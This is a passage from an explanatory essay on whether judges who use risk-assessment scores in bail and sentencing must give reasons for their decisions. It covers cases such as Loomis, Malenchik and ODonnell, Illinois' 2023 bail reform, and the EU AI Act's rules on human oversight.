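- nobody had yet tested it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
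- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

In *Loomis*, the court also required a judge who considers a score to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This duty applies even when the judge agrees with the score, which makes it almost the reverse of a departure rule, under which a judge can follow the score without explanation.

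This is easier than it sounds, because COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and the court accepted Loomis's criminal history as one of the other factors supporting his sentence. A judge can therefore cite a defendant's arrests as independent support even though the score already counted them. Philadelphia's bail judges did much the same when they explained departures.

A judge can also give the explanation after sentencing. The five warnings didn't exist when Loomis was sentenced, but the court upheld his sentence partly because the judge later said the scores had made no difference. People are bad at judging what they would have done without a piece of information, and a judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to play down a score's influence. This judge also said the high scores had "reinforced" the other factors, which suggests the scores had some influence.

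*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court used judges' discretion to ease its worries about COMPAS without reducing the harm. The weak duty to explain supports that view. The duty would restrain judges only if an appeal court overturned a sentence when the judge's reasons besides the score merely repeated it.

Two justices wanted a clearer rule. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, though a transcript will rarely show which the judge did. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant, whether they followed the score or rejected it. That duty would be hard to meet, because the state's highest court couldn't find out how the tool worked.

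### Indiana's more welcoming rule

Indiana had faced the same question six years earlier. Anthony Malenchik, who was about 20, admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. He scored 41, which counted as high risk, on the LSI-R, a questionnaire that covers criminal record, work, family, friends, attitudes and other areas. The trial judge mentioned the score twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

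In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), all five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence. They held that a high score is not an aggravating circumstance (a fact that justifies a harsher sentence) and should not determine the sentence's length. Judges may use the score to decide how a person serves the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or order treatment. But suspending two years of a six-year sentence means two fewer years in prison, so it is hard to separate the length of a sentence from the way a person serves it.

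The Indiana Supreme Court was much more enthusiastic about scores than Wisconsin's. It encouraged judges to use them, required no warnings, and rejected a lower court's statement in *Rhodes v. State* that relying on scores to set a sentence was an abuse of discretion. It also did not object to a score that repeated facts already before the judge. Indiana judges must already give reasonably detailed reasons for a sentence, so the court added no special duty for scores.

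Malenchik had less to check than Loomis because the defence received the results in the pre-sentence report but not the scoring sheets. The sheets matter because many LSI-R answers are opinions. A probation officer might have to decide, for example, whether a person's family life has "some room for improvement" or a clear need for it. The court said a defendant could present contrary evidence or question how the officer did the assessment, but this is difficult without seeing the officer's answers.

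On the same day, the court decided the case of a defendant convicted of child molesting, who complained that the trial judge hadn't treated a fairly low score as a reason for leniency. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) reports that the justices cited *Malenchik*, under which a score is neither aggravating nor mitigating. This rule treats high and low scores alike, but it takes away the main benefit a defendant could hope for from a low score. A low scorer in Kentucky's bail courts could at least point to a recommendation. Indiana's appeal judges have continued to apply the rule, and the later cases listed in vLex's *J.S. v. State* (2010) include one from 2023.

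### Whether the Wisconsin warnings change decisions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings in an experiment summarised in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed fifty past cases, each with a COMPAS-style prediction, to 878 Americans who had jury experience and asked whether they would grant bail. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

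The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who later reoffended. Neither plainer wording nor an added statement that the predictions weren't very accurate made a real difference.

Participants did follow the machine's advice less often in one version, where the researchers told them how well they were doing, paid them for correct answers and added strong graphical warnings. But they rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth. This result is plausible, because people who get a general warning learn that some predictions are wrong but not which ones.

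The participants weren't judges and were deciding on bail instead of sentences, so judges at sentencing might react differently. But a Wisconsin judge may see the same paragraph in hundreds of reports, and repetition is unlikely to make it more effective. A warning that Cole's form lists another man's missed court date would be more useful than five general warnings.

### Fifty thousand written opinions

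The strongest judicial argument against written reasons comes from *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how Harris County, Texas, set bail for people accused of minor crimes. The hearings often lasted seconds, and officials told defendants not to speak. About 90% of the time, officials set bail at the amount listed on a fixed schedule. The county had its own points system, but when pretrial officers recommended release without payment, hearing officers refused 66% of the time. A second hearing changed the result in fewer than 1% of cases.

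The trial judge had held that due process required a written statement of the evidence before officials could demand money from someone who couldn't pay. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the county was violating the Constitution, but refused to require "50,000 written opinions per year". It feared the extra work would do more harm than good, partly because defendants benefit from quick hearings. Officials had to give case-specific reasons for detaining poor defendants, but didn't have to write them down. The court also required notice, a hearing within 48 hours and an impartial decision-maker.

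If a short written reason takes four minutes, 50,000 of them would take only about 3,300 hours, or roughly the working year of two people. Not everyone arrested would need one, since some can pay. Delay is a stronger objection. Smith notes that up to 45 people appeared in a single session, for a minute or two each. Four more minutes per person would keep the last one waiting an extra three hours, although an official could write the reasons after the session.

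A spoken reason is quicker, but it leaves a useful record only if someone records the hearing. It also makes stock phrases more likely. The court required case-specific reasons, which would rule out a bare "flight risk", but someone held for a few days on a minor charge has little chance to complain if that is all the judge says.

*ODonnell* is no longer binding. The full court overruled it on different grounds in *Daves v. Dallas County* (2023), holding that federal courts should generally stay out of such disputes about state bail procedures. Lawyers who raise the argument in state courts can still use *ODonnell*'s analysis of whether judges must give reasons.

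The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, went further in *Schultz v. Alabama* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Alabama County's Bail System Withstands Constitutional Challenge* (2022) reports that people in Cullman County who could pay left jail within 90 minutes of booking, while poor defendants could wait up to 72 hours for a hearing. A trial judge had ordered the county to stop running this system. A divided panel reversed the order because it in effect guaranteed poor defendants immediate release, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw.

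Smith reports that the Eleventh Circuit also refused to make judges explain aloud how the factors in the bail law applied, because it thought the administrative burden would be too great. This refusal is harder to defend than the Fifth Circuit's position. A judge who has considered the factors can mention the important ones in half a minute. Being unable to do so may be a sign that the judge hasn't considered them.

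The two courts may also have disagreed about how much a defendant's freedom before trial matters. The Fifth Circuit called it particularly important for people accused of minor crimes. The Eleventh said there was "no fundamental right to pretrial release", as quoted in an *Amicus Brief* (2023) that urged the Supreme Court to intervene. A court that gives less weight to the defendant's freedom will more easily conclude that half a minute of explanation is too much to require. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *Edwards v. Cofield*, a later Alabama ruling.

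### Who gets a reason under a departure rule

Departure rules may look like a sensible answer to the worry about burden, since judges need to explain only some of their decisions. They also restrain arbitrary harshness. In Houston, such a rule would have forced hearing officers to explain why they demanded money in the 66% of cases where pretrial officers had recommended otherwise, and the record would have shown that the hearing officers were not deciding each case individually.

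But a departure rule requires an explanation only when the judge disagrees with the recommendation, whereas due process depends on whether the person lost their liberty. The table compares a two-way departure rule with the duties in *Loomis* and *ODonnell*. At a bail hearing, "harsh" means bail that a poor defendant can't pay.

| The judge's decision | Departure rule | *Loomis*, sentencing | *ODonnell*, bail |
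|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, in line with the score | No reason | Reasons other than the score | Case-specific reason |
| Harsh, against the score | Reason | Reasons for the sentence | Case-specific reason |
| Lenient, in line with the score | No reason | Reasons other than the score | No reason |
| Lenient, against the score | Reason | Reasons for the sentence | No reason |

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges departed from the tool's advice in about 19 of every 100 cases, jailing 10 people and releasing 9. They jailed another 7 people in line with the tool's advice. If judges had to explain every departure in either direction, they would write 19 explanations, but none for those 7 people. A rule that required a reason for every detention would need only 17 explanations and cover everyone jailed.

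Those 7 people may need a reason more than the other 10 do, because nobody has told them whether the judge thought about their case or simply read the recommendation. *Loomis* suggests that letting a score alone decide a case would raise a due process problem, but an appeal court can't detect this if judges can follow the score without giving reasons. In Houston, not owning a car added as many points as a previous conviction. Under a departure rule, a judge there could have followed the score without giving a reason to someone whose poverty had raised it enough to lose them a recommendation of release.

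Requiring judges to explain only their departures also makes the score harder to contest. If the tool recommends detention, Cole has to persuade the judge that it is wrong about him and give the judge a reason good enough to write down. The prosecutor need only point to the recommendation. The law in *Salerno*, by contrast, required prosecutors to prove the case for detention with clear and convincing evidence. A departure rule doesn't formally remove that burden, but it can weaken it in practice. Until 2018, New Jersey openly removed much of the burden by providing that a recommendation against release could be sufficient evidence for detention.

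Departure rules do little to give defendants notice, because they require the judge to explain a decision after making it. A defendant needs to see the score and the answers it is based on before the judge decides. In Kentucky, judges decided by phone without the defendant, so Cole wouldn't have heard the judge's reason even if it was a good one.

Explanations help with review, but unevenly. A higher court can test a release more easily when the judge has explained it, as New Jersey's did in the case of Jonathan Mercedes, than it can test a detention with no explanation. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, complain that criminal justice lacks the detailed standards for reviewing risk assessments that other areas of law have. Without such standards, appeal judges will concentrate on whatever reasons are in the file.

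A defendant also can't assume that a judge who breaks a departure rule has violated the Constitution. The Fifth Circuit explained in *ODonnell* that state law can create a liberty interest, but the federal Constitution determines what procedure must protect it. If a judge ignores a state rule and gives no reason, Cole has to look first to whatever remedy the state provides. In New York parole cases, for example, a missing reason can lead to a new hearing.

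### The direction of the recommendation

A good answer to the argument from one-sided reasons is that a presumption of release protects a defendant whether it comes from a constitution, a statute or a risk score. When Kentucky's law recommends releasing Cole, a rule that makes the judge justify money bail puts the burden on whoever wants to keep him in jail, as *Salerno* would. And if a policy never recommends detention, which is how the PSA's supporters want localities to write their grids, nobody can end up in jail because a judge followed a recommendation.

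This answers most of the objection for people with low scores, but those above the cut-off get no presumption from the score and may get no explanation either. Cole loses his claim to a reason at 14 points, although he is awaiting trial and the law still presumes him innocent. A presumption in a statute can cover everybody, as *Salerno*'s did for most defendants, but one that depends on a score covers only the people policymakers chose to include. New Jersey avoids this gap by requiring written reasons for every detention as well as for departures.

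When the recommendation is to detain, the answer fails completely. The judge can jail Cole without explanation but must give written reasons to release him. Due process doesn't support this arrangement, because it protects people from the government and gives the government no right to an explanation when someone goes free. Lawmakers may have other reasons for wanting one. Victims and voters may fairly ask why a judge released a dangerous person, and an explanation helps prosecutors appeal.

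Those reasons concern public safety and accountability, and lawmakers should weigh them against the releases that the extra burden prevents. But they don't explain why the duty should apply only to release, as it does under North Carolina's 2025 law.

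## Other ways to require reasons

A legislature can require judges to explain their decisions even when they follow a risk score. Smith, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, proposes requiring written reasons for every bail order except release on the defendant's own promise to return. Whether Cole has 13 points or 14, a judge who sets his bail at $500 would have to write down why a promise isn't enough, why the amount is $500, and how the facts of his case bear on the factors in the state's bail law. The judge would also have to give a written reason for ordering him to see a pretrial officer every week.

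Smith exempts release on a promise to make it the easy choice, since a judge in a hurry can skip writing reasons by letting the person go home. The drawback is that written reasons might help another judge who later has to reconsider the conditions.

### The case for writing, and the objections

Bail laws call for far more thought than most hearings allow. Massachusetts lists fifteen factors for judges to consider, from family ties to mental illness. A judge who spends a minute on each defendant can't get through such a list. Smith argues that having to write reasons would make judges work through it. The support for this comes mostly from legal scholars' accounts of how writing exposes weak reasoning. Liu's experiment with Chinese judges also supports it, though waiting a minute helped those judges about as much as writing did.

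A better argument is that the decision to jail someone before trial influences the verdict so much that it arguably deserves a paragraph of explanation. Smith cites a study of Harris County, Texas, by Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, who found that pretrial detention made people accused of misdemeanours 25% more likely to plead guilty, for reasons unrelated to guilt. About 17% of the jailed defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been released.

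Thinking harder could also make some judges harsher, because they may notice dangers they would have missed with only a minute's thought. Smith accepts this and counts it as an improvement if the danger is real.

The obvious objection is that writing reasons would slow courts down. Smith admits this, and regards it as partly an advantage. Courts get through millions of minor cases a year only because they spend so little time on each. If judges had to write a paragraph for every restriction, prosecutors might bring fewer petty cases and judges might release more people. But this is a risky way to help defendants, because some would be in jail while they waited in the backlog, and lawmakers might drop the rule rather than accept fewer prosecutions.

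To stop a backlog from keeping people locked up, Smith would add a deadline, for example 48 hours after the arrest. If the judge missed it, the defendant would be released automatically, without a lawyer having to file anything. Sooner or later, though, the rule would free a dangerous person because of a clerical error, and one such case could be enough to get the rule repealed. A legislature could reduce the risk by sending cases with the most serious charges to a second judge when the first misses the deadline.

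Boilerplate reasons are the hardest problem. Smith would require facts specific to the defendant, and would have a second judge promptly review the order using only the reasons the first judge gave. Suppose the first judge writes "flight risk" and sets bail that Cole can't pay. Cole's file contains a missed court date and an open case, which might justify the bail. In New York's registration cases, an appeal court can uphold a decision by finding such reasons in the record, even if the first judge didn't state them. Under Smith's proposal the second judge can't, so the stock phrase wouldn't keep the order in force and Cole would go home.

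The review has to be fast and automatic. Half of the cases against jailed misdemeanour defendants in Harris County ended within 3.2 days, mostly in guilty pleas. Ordinary appeals are rare at this level. According to research that Smith cites, defendants appeal about eight of every 10,000 misdemeanour convictions in the United States and win about one.

Kentucky's experience suggests that the automatic release matters more than the review. A court rule there requires a judge to review the bail of anyone still in jail after 24 hours and to give written reasons for leaving it unchanged. Smith cites reporting from 2015 that Kentucky judges often just wrote or said "flight risk" or "danger". In North Carolina, an appeal court treated a missing written reason as a technical violation that had no effect unless the defendant could show harm. Federal judges sometimes ignore such duties too. In one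 kind of securities case, they made the findings required by statute only about 13.5% of the time.

### Illinois since 2023

Illinois has tried something similar statewide since September 2023, when it became the first state to abolish money bail. Its current statute, *Denial of pretrial release*, lets a judge jail a defendant before trial only on certain charges and if the prosecutor asks. The prosecutor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the case against the defendant is strong, that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no conditions of release would deal with that risk.

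Every detention order must include a written summary of the judge's reasons, including why a less restrictive option would not be enough. At each later court date, the judge must find that detention is still necessary. Either side can appeal.

Most courts in Illinois use the PSA, but the duty to give written reasons applies whether or not a judge uses it. As for risk tools, the statute provides only that they may not be the sole basis for refusing release. A judge can satisfy this rule by also mentioning the charge, so it has little effect on its own, much like the duty in *Loomis* to give reasons besides the score.

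Smith cites early research in which the median hearing in some Illinois courts went from four minutes to sixteen, partly because judges wanted to leave an adequate record for appeal. Judges also began to give more specific explanations. Reutter reports in *Illinois Pretrial Incarceration Becomes Less Random* that a first-year study from Loyola University Chicago found fewer people going to jail and more deliberation over who did. The written finding is not the only possible cause of these changes, because the law also ended money bail and put the burden of proof on prosecutors.

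Appeals of bail decisions rose from 171 in the ten years before the law to 1,899 in its first three months, more than 400 times the earlier rate. These counts come from Theis and Doherty, the state's chief justice and the judge who led a task force on the problem. At least half of the time, no appeal lawyer filed a written argument, and the appeal rested on a boilerplate notice from the defence that contained little about the case.

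In April 2024 the state's highest court changed its rules so that, before appealing, a defence lawyer must ask the trial judge to reconsider, and must explain the request in enough detail for an appeal court to use. Appeals then fell by 88%, according to the Cook County Record's *SAFE-T Act pretrial jailing appeals drop 88% after court rule changes*. (The SAFE-T Act is the larger law that contains the bail reform.) The task force's chair said the court had found "a sweet spot". That may be right, but overworked defence lawyers may also have lacked the time to prepare some appeals that deserved to succeed.

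Appeal courts partly enforced the duty to write. The ruling in *People v. Rivas* (McBride, 2024) reversed a detention order because it contained no written summary of reasons, and sent the case back for a proper one. New Jersey's courts used the same weak remedy in *Baker*. *People v. Mansoori* (Illinois State Bar Association, 2024) reports a reversal because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings about whether detention should continue. But the standard for what judges write is low. In *People v. Brown* (Illinois State Bar Association, 2024), the appeal court upheld a written order that it thought could have been more detailed.

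### Stock phrases return

*Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes what volunteers saw at Chicago's main criminal courthouse. The volunteers worked for the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, which had campaigned for the law. In late 2023 they mostly praised the hearings, and one wrote that judges treated two people accused of the same crime as individuals. Volunteers returned in spring 2025 and watched 167 detention hearings. Judges jailed the defendant in 73.8% of them and often repeated the same wording to explain why.

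About two-thirds of the cases involved possessing a gun without using it. Judges have to explain why release with an ankle monitor wouldn't be enough, and one volunteer heard the same answer in nearly every case: "electronic monitoring keeps track of where you are but not what you're doing". This stock answer is better than "flight risk" because it addresses the legal test, but it is true of any defendant on a monitor, so it can't explain why a particular one needs to be in jail.

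Low scores didn't help defendants much either. Nearly a third of the defendants had the lowest score for missing court and one of the two lowest for a new arrest. Judges jailed 58.7% of them and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring. The rule against relying solely on a score didn't protect these people, because judges were jailing them despite their low scores.

The chief judge's office told WTTW News that the overall detention figure of 73.8% was "misleading" because the law sets no quota for detention or release (*Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk*, 2026). That is a fair point. The low-score figures are harder to dismiss, but they cover only about 46 people, and prosecutors had sought detention for all of them. A new chief prosecutor, who took office in December 2024, had also begun requiring her staff to seek detention for certain gun charges.

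The volunteers didn't compare what judges said with the written orders, which may have been more specific. Still, the spoken reasons became formulaic in less than two years, even though Illinois requires written reasons, allows appeals and has a strong presumption of release. A lawmaker could require the judge to address the score whenever it is low. The judge would then have to explain in writing why a defendant with no record of missing court is dangerous anyway, which remarks about ankle monitors wouldn't do.

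### Reasons on a form

Dauphin County, Pennsylvania, deals with the timing problem by requiring judges to give written reasons when they rule. The judge must fill in a standard form for any money bail or detention, even if the defendant can pay. A judge can still decide first and write the reasons a minute or two later, but can't wait to see whether anybody appeals. Smith treats the rule as a model but gives no figures on how well judges follow it.

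Oklahoma's highest criminal court approved an optional bail checklist for judges in October 2025. Its boxes include "Is unemployed" and "Receives public benefits". It also covers whether the defendant can afford the bail imposed. Smith sees it as a useful reminder and a source of data, since an auditor could count how often judges set bail that they knew the defendant couldn't pay. But ticking a box takes much less thought than writing a sentence.

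A tick can also be ambiguous. Alabama judges used a similar form, with fourteen boxes for factors they had considered and two blank lines for anything else. The federal trial judge in *Schultz* objected that a tick didn't show whether a factor had counted for or against the defendant. If a judge in Oklahoma ticks "Is unemployed" for Cole, the tick might mean that he has less reason to stay in town or that he can't afford much bail. To challenge the order, his lawyer would need to know which the judge meant. The appeal court in *Schultz* thought the form was good enough because most of its factors were simply present or absent, but that doesn't answer the objection. Two boxes for each factor, one for each direction, would mostly fix this with almost no extra work.

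### How each rule changes the judge's choice

The table compares these designs using the earlier model of a bail judge and the same invented numbers, with the judge's burden of giving a proper reason set at 0.25. It shows the risk above which the judge sets harsh bail under each design. The last column estimates the workload using data from the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where harsh bail means the person stayed in jail.

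| The judge must explain | No recommendation | Recommendation to release | Recommendation to detain | Explanations per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 25% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Every departure | 20% | 31.25% | 12.5% | 19 |
| Harsher departures only | 20% | 31.25% | 16.7% | 10 |
| Every harsh order | 25% | 31.25% | 20.8% | 17 |
| Every order | 20% | 25% | 16.7% | 100 |

Requiring judges to explain only harsher departures is the least burdensome option. It keeps the protection that a departure rule gives to people with low scores, but lets judges release someone against a recommendation to detain without having to explain why. The evidence for duties that apply in one direction is fairly good, but it comes from the antibiotics trial and the change in federal contracting rules, not from courts. Kentucky's 2011 law is the nearest example from bail, but no study isolates the effect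 of its duty to explain.

This design does not help Cole at 14 points. Requiring a reason for every harsh order, as Illinois does for detention, protects him at any score. Suppose the judge puts his risk at 23%. Under a departure rule, the threshold at 14 points is 20%, so he has to pay. If every harsh order needs a reason, the threshold rises to 25% and he goes home. Smith's version would require more than 17 explanations per 100 cases, because it also covers supervision and other conditions.

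Massachusetts has a narrower requirement. A judge who sets bail that is likely to keep a defendant in jail for a long time because they can't afford it must explain, in writing or on a recording, why no lower bail or other condition would work and how the judge arrived at the amount.

### Reasons for following the score as well

A judge who has to explain every order, including those that follow the score, gains nothing by agreeing with it. In the table, the thresholds under this rule are the same as with no duty at all, because the 0.25 applies to both choices and cancels out. The rule therefore helps only if writing improves the judge's thinking or someone reviews the reasons. The best evidence for this design comes from the automation experiments, where accountability for overall accuracy helped students but not professional pilots.

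Under this rule, everyone gets a reason, including victims and prosecutors, but it also requires by far the most work. At four minutes per case, a judge with thirty cases in a morning would spend two extra hours writing, and would very likely end up using one stock paragraph for release and another for jail.

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026) would require judges to give written reasons when they refuse to detain someone, as they already must when they agree to. In the model, this lowers the threshold from 25% back to 20%, which should lead judges to jail more people. The bill would also add to the data the state collects each judge's name and the number of detention requests the judge granted and refused. A judge who expects voters to see those numbers may fear more blame for releasing people, which would lower the threshold further. The bill was referred to a House committee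 in February 2026.

The bill has decent arguments in its favor, since prosecutors can appeal a release and need to know the grounds for it. A short spoken reason on a recording would give them most of what they need and take the judge much less effort.

### Telling judges how their departures turned out

A court could also let judges depart without giving reasons and later tell them how those cases turned out. This would take judges almost no time, and the work would fall to whoever collects the data. If it works, it protects both the public and defendants who come before judges with poor instincts about risk. Illinois law already provides for county-level data on new arrests, missed court dates and how judges' decisions compare with risk scores, so a state would not have to build such reports from scratch.

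Judges can find out that a defendant they released has reoffended or missed court, but they can't find out whether a defendant they jailed would have done so. A judge who gets letters only about the releases that went badly will learn to jail more people.

A fairer report would come once a year, include the releases that went well, and show what happened when other judges released people like those this judge jailed. It might show Cole's judge that 80 of every 100 people with Cole's score came back to court. Chance would still affect any one judge's numbers. If a judge releases 40 people a year against the recommendation and each has a 20% chance of misconduct, eight will misbehave on average, but the number in a given year could easily be anywhere from four to twelve.

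The closest evidence again comes from the antibiotics trial, where telling doctors how they compared with their peers reduced unnecessary prescribing. Those doctors could see what good practice looked like, but bail judges would be compared with colleagues who may be no better at predicting risk. If a report ranked judges only by how often they followed the score, they would mostly learn to follow it.

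### Europe's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on those who build and buy a tool and doesn't require the judge to justify ignoring it. Its high-risk category includes any AI system that helps a court interpret facts or apply the law to them, and many of the tools that police and other law enforcement bodies use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Article 14 requires makers to design such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output in any case. The court or agency using it must choose overseers with the training and authority to do this.

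Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. This is nearly the reverse of a departure rule, because it entitles the person to an explanation when the decision relied on the system.

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so they may not bind any court yet. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Because of the word "solely", many systems could fall outside the ban, and a simple points checklist may not count as AI under the Act.

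Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which criticised *Loomis*, Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies then make a faulty tool look acceptable, since the agency can say that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human and not on whoever chose the tool.

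Much of the evidence from bail courts fits this. Telling a judge to remember automation bias is a general warning, much like Wisconsin's, which didn't change decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. But a defender of oversight can reply that the freedom to disagree is valuable even if people use it imperfectly. Officials in Dane County needlessly required cash bail from fewer people than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations, and the judge in Jonathan Mercedes's case caught a scoring error.

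The reply doesn't really contradict Green, who doesn't propose making the algorithm's output binding. Green would require an agency to show that a tool suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it before adopting it, and then to put the plan to a public vote or a similar democratic check. New York's sex-offender form would have trouble at the first step, before anyone had to decide how much proof to require for a departure from it.
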